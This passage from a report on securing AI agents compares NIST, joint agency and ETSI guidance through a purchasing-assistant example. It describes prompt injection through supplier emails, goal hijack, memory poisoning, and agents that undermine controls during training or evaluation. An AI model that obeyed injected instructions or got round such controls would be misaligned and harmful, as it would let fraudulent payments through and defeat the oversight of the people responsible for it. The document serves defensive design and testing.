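Designers can already use NIST's work on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) covers ten design tenets that NIST published in October. The tenets give each agent its own identity, separate from the people it works for, and minimal access that is temporary and easy to revoke. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and keep its actions in a log it cannot alter. Preventing a confused deputy attack requires several of the tenets together. Under the tenets, the purchasing assistant should have its own account, so that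 the payment log distinguishes its actions from those of the twelve team members. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

ExecutiveGov describes incident practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote for developers of the most advanced models, whose agents may act without instruction and undermine controls during training or evaluation. A finance team does not develop such models, but the five phases (preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting) would also suit its incident plan under Manage.

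### Agent profiles of the framework

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* allows for profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or use. NIST has written one for generative AI, and in its request for information it recommends that profile's discussion of information security as relevant to agents. None of the agent projects described above is an AI RMF profile for agents.

Other organisations have tried to fill that gap. The University of California, Berkeley has an agentic profile, and the Cloud Security Alliance has a draft of one. These profiles keep NIST's functions and add considerations specific to agents, so they mainly help teams that already use the framework and want to know what to add to each part.

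AAGATE, a governance platform for agents, instead assigns MAESTRO, the seven-layer method, to the Map function. This gives a team a procedure for finding threats, which Map does not provide. MAESTRO suits MAP 4 best because it examines a system's components layer by layer, and its ratings of likelihood and impact can feed into MAP 5.1. But a team cannot use it to decide what the assistant is for, how much money the finance director is prepared to lose, or whether the company needs an agent at all. A team that follows AAGATE still has to write MAP 1 and most of MAP 3 itself, and should do so first, because MAESTRO's ratings are of little use until someone has decided which losses matter.

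## What official secure-design guidance asks of agent developers

NIST's framework gives the finance team a structure for recording its decisions, but the team still has to choose the protections. Other official documents are more specific. The main one about agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies issued in May 2026.

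### The documents and their status

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the development of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023). The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, both contributed to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. A presentation by Scott Cadzow describes the standard's forerunner, TS 104 223, as based on the UK's public consultation on a code.

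NIST SP 800-218A (2024) adds practices for generative AI to NIST's framework for secure software development. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published AI security guidelines in 2024 and has since written an addendum on agents.

| Document | Status | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on agents (2026) | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators of agents |
| Secure AI guidelines (2023) | Advice | Providers of AI systems |
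| UK code (2025) | Voluntary code | Organisations that develop or run AI systems |
| EN 304 223 (2025) | European standard | Developers, system operators and data custodians |
| NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | Advice | Producers of AI models and of systems built on them |
| Singapore's addendum | Advice, released for public consultation | System owners |

In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Even the requirements bind a company only if it chooses to follow the standard, or if a contract or law obliges it to. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223, so a company shouldn't assume that following it satisfies the EU's AI Act.

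### Controlled context

The joint guidance groups its design advice under four headings. The first, controlled context, covers the data from tools and memory that enters the model's context window. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agents to consider how trustworthy each source is. They recommend a clear instruction hierarchy in the prompt, and grounding, which means retrieving relevant information for the model so that it makes fewer errors.

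Instruction hierarchies and grounding do little against prompt injection. Attacks adapted to instruction hierarchies have often defeated them, and grounding adds more text to the context. If the purchasing assistant retrieved old supplier emails to ground its replies, suppliers would have more ways to influence it. The guidance under this heading doesn't recommend keeping untrusted text away from the planning model or adding checks in ordinary code that use a source's trust level.

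### Oversight mechanisms

Under the second heading, the agencies say people should be able to watch and interrupt a running task, approve decisions, and audit and reverse actions afterwards. They also say an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work by itself.

The agencies also want designers to define explicit control flows that keep the agent's planning within its authorised objectives. This is their most direct design advice on goal hijack. A fixed plan for each payment run would be one way to follow it.

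In their chapter on operating agents, the agencies add that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. A hijacked purchasing assistant that could decide this itself might classify a fraudulent payment as routine. Their examples of actions that need review include resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would rank a payment as much riskier than a draft reply.

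### Identity management

Under the third heading, developers should give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A trusted registry should link each identity to an authorised role, and any agent or key missing from the registry should be denied access. Agents and services should authenticate each other on every call, and each agent should have only the permissions its approved tasks need.

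These measures would stop an attacker's program from posing as the purchasing assistant, but a supplier's email could still redirect the real assistant, which holds valid keys. The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, but the assistant's signature on a payment would prove only that the assistant had requested it.

The timing of permission checks also matters. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can therefore use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies say sensitive functions should require a check for each request. Checking each request can also take account of what the agent has read since it started.

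### Defence in depth

Under the fourth heading, the agencies ask for several overlapping controls, so that one failure does not expose the whole system. They want controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They also recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what one agent can pass to another.

Overlapping controls help most when different attacks defeat them. In the chapter on development, the agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of false payment requests. The chance that both miss one is

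P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

If two controls each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. But if both run on the same model and the same wording always fools both, they will still miss 10%. A payment tool that ignores account numbers from the model would be a better second control, because wording cannot fool it.

### How the joint guidance treats the two threats

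The agencies cover injected instructions in several places, though they do not use the term goal hijack. They describe prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They explain how web search can bring injected text into an agent's context. They recommend comparing a running agent's current objectives with an approved specification before it acts.

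The official guidance says much less about memory. It describes memory as a component of an agent, a source of text that may contain an injection, and something operators should monitor. The listed risks do not include false content that an agent saves and later acts on. The entry on data poisoning concerns corrupted training data, so it does not discuss how to delete a poisoned memory or trace its origin.

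This omission affects how a team might apply the advice on defence in depth. When the purchasing assistant saves a note on Monday and retrieves it on Thursday, the note never leaves the system. A team that placed controls only where information enters or leaves would check neither the write nor the retrieval. The team could sensibly treat each session as a separate system, so that every write is an exit and every retrieval an entrance, but the agencies do not state this interpretation.

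Some of the guidance's general advice would also help protect memory. It calls for agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, and for logs of the information that tools retrieved. Applying this to an agent's notes would require provenance labels. The guidance also recommends versioning and rollback to return an agent to known-good behaviour. These would have to cover the notes as well as the software and the model.

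### Threat modelling in the wrong chapter

The agencies say that security begins at the design stage, but they put their main advice on threat modelling in the deployment chapter, partly because of the intended readers. The design chapter is mainly for developers, while the deployment chapter is for vendors and operators, who need to know how a finished agent would change the risks to their existing systems. The threat libraries recommended to developers are also less suitable. For deployment, the agencies recommend OWASP's generative AI project and MITRE ATLAS, which deal with attacks on AI. For development, they use an appendix to recommend the OWASP Top 10:2025, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE D3FEND, which mainly cover web applications and conventional attacks and defences. A developer who used only the appendix could write a thorough threat model without covering prompt injection.

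The agencies acknowledge that existing frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents. They recommend STPA-Sec, the method that starts from unacceptable losses, because risks in agent systems often come from interactions between components. The recommendation appears in a chapter on future risks, but developers can use the method on a design now, since the agencies say it suits "notional" systems as well as ones in operation.

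The older documents put threat modelling earlier, at the design stage. The 2023 guidelines and the ETSI document both include it under secure design, and NIST SP 800-218A covers it as part of designing software to meet security requirements.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The agencies' most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies do not define either term.

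The purchasing assistant would probably fail this test because it can pay up to 5,000 pounds a day unattended and reads confidential prices. The team could keep the assistant for reading invoices and drafting replies, and have a member of staff or an ordinary program make the payments. A language model may add little to the payment step, since the payment tool already takes the account and the amount from the company's records. The agencies suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value.

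Elsewhere, the guidance seems to allow riskier uses. It describes agents in critical infrastructure and defence, and recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. One way to reconcile these passages with the restriction is to treat low-risk use as the default and human approval as a safeguard for exceptions. The agencies conclude that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, which supports a cautious reading.

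A team that decides to exceed the limit should record the decision, the reason for it, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Calling invoice payments "low-risk" because each one is small would hide the decision.

### What the European standard requires

ETSI sets out 13 principles, four of them under secure design. Its definitions would make the company behind the purchasing assistant both a developer, because it built the system, and a system operator, because it runs it. The company's main duties at the design stage would be to:

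- assess and document the business need, the security risks and the planned mitigations before deciding to create the system
- ensure that the design withstands adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure
- grant only the permissions on other systems that the assistant needs to function, and assess their risks
- analyse threats, and repeat the analysis when someone adds or changes a setting or configuration option
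- build technical measures to support human oversight wherever the company relies on it to control a risk

ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. The duty to withstand such attacks makes more sense for the whole system than for the model alone, because nobody could show that a current language model meets it on its own. The purchasing assistant's model may follow a malicious email, but the system still withstands the attack if the payment tool refuses the payment.

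The standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. Its example attacks for threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, and the standard has no provision on agent memory. A company could cover all three examples without considering attacks through its supplier mailbox. The general duty to analyse threats would still apply, but an assessor who worked from the examples might not notice the omission.

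Developers who identify a threat they cannot resolve must tell system operators, who must then tell users. This duty is especially relevant to prompt injection, because nobody has a complete fix for it. For the purchasing assistant, this means warning the finance team that a supplier's email can influence a draft reply, and explaining what to check before sending it.

### Explicit requirements and inferences

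The joint guidance addresses agents specifically, while ETSI's standard covers AI systems in general. Neither explicitly asks for all the main protections against goal hijack and memory poisoning.

| Question | Joint guidance | ETSI's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is a threat model required at the design stage? | Explicit advice to understand threats at design; detailed advice on threat modelling comes under deployment | Explicit requirement to analyse threats, under secure design |
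| Must the design separate untrusted content? | Explicit advice on an instruction hierarchy and the trust level of sources; hiding text from the planning model is an inference | Inference from the duties to sanitise inputs and withstand attacks |
| Must the design control memory? | Explicit advice to monitor memory interactions; write checks and expiry dates are inferences | Inference from the advice that operators be able to restore a known good state |
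| Must a person approve actions? | Explicit advice for high-impact actions | Explicit recommendation to enable human oversight; approval of each action is an inference |
| Must the team revise the analysis after a change? | Explicit advice to keep assessing agents against evolving threat models; a review for each new tool is an inference | Explicit requirement after a change to a setting or configuration option; new security tests recommended after a major update |

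The two documents differ most on how much risk is acceptable. The agencies limit the kinds of task an agent should do. ETSI lets system operators choose controls according to their cost and the company's risk tolerance, so a company willing to lose more money could accept weaker controls. The finance director could approve unattended payments under ETSI's approach, whereas the agencies' approach would first require someone to show that paying invoices is low-risk.

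The agencies and ETSI also differ on human approval. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, whereas ETSI only recommends designing for human oversight and doesn't specify its form. The stricter advice is better for a payment that the company cannot recover, but an extra approval would only take up time for a draft that someone will read anyway.

### Turning general advice into tests

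Much of the wording is too general for a tester to decide whether a design complies. For example, a "major" update could be a new model, a new tool or a one-word change to the system prompt. A developer can solve this by writing a specific test for each provision, as in these examples for the purchasing assistant.

| Provision | Source | Test |
|---|---|---|
| People can interrupt a running task | Joint guidance | Stop a run of ten payments after the third; the bank must receive no further requests |
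| The agent stops and asks for help in uncertain cases | Joint guidance | Submit an invoice that matches two open orders; the assistant must not pay it and must alert the team |
| Agents missing from the registry have no access | Joint guidance | Remove the assistant from the registry during a session; its next order lookup must fail |
| The agent considers the trust level of its sources | Joint guidance | Change the label on a proof of delivery from "company record" to "supplier email"; the payment tool must stop accepting it |
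| The system withstands adversarial attacks | ETSI | Replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden action; all the requests must fail |
| Operators can restore a known good state | ETSI | Add a false note, then restore the previous day's notes; the false note must be gone and the earlier notes intact |
| Major updates receive new security tests | ETSI | Try to release a new model version without a test report; the release system must block it |

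Passing these tests would give an assessor something specific to dispute, though it would not prove compliance with every reading of the provisions. If the assessor thinks an invoice matching two orders is too easy a case, for instance, the team can add a harder one. ETSI's TS 104 216 gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard, so a company that expects a formal assessment should compare its tests with it.

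The team should record which controls a document explicitly requires, which the team inferred, and which it added for its own reasons. The rule that no note may authorise a payment belongs in the last group, because neither the agencies nor ETSI mentions it. The team should also record which version of Singapore's addendum it used, since the wording may change after consultation.
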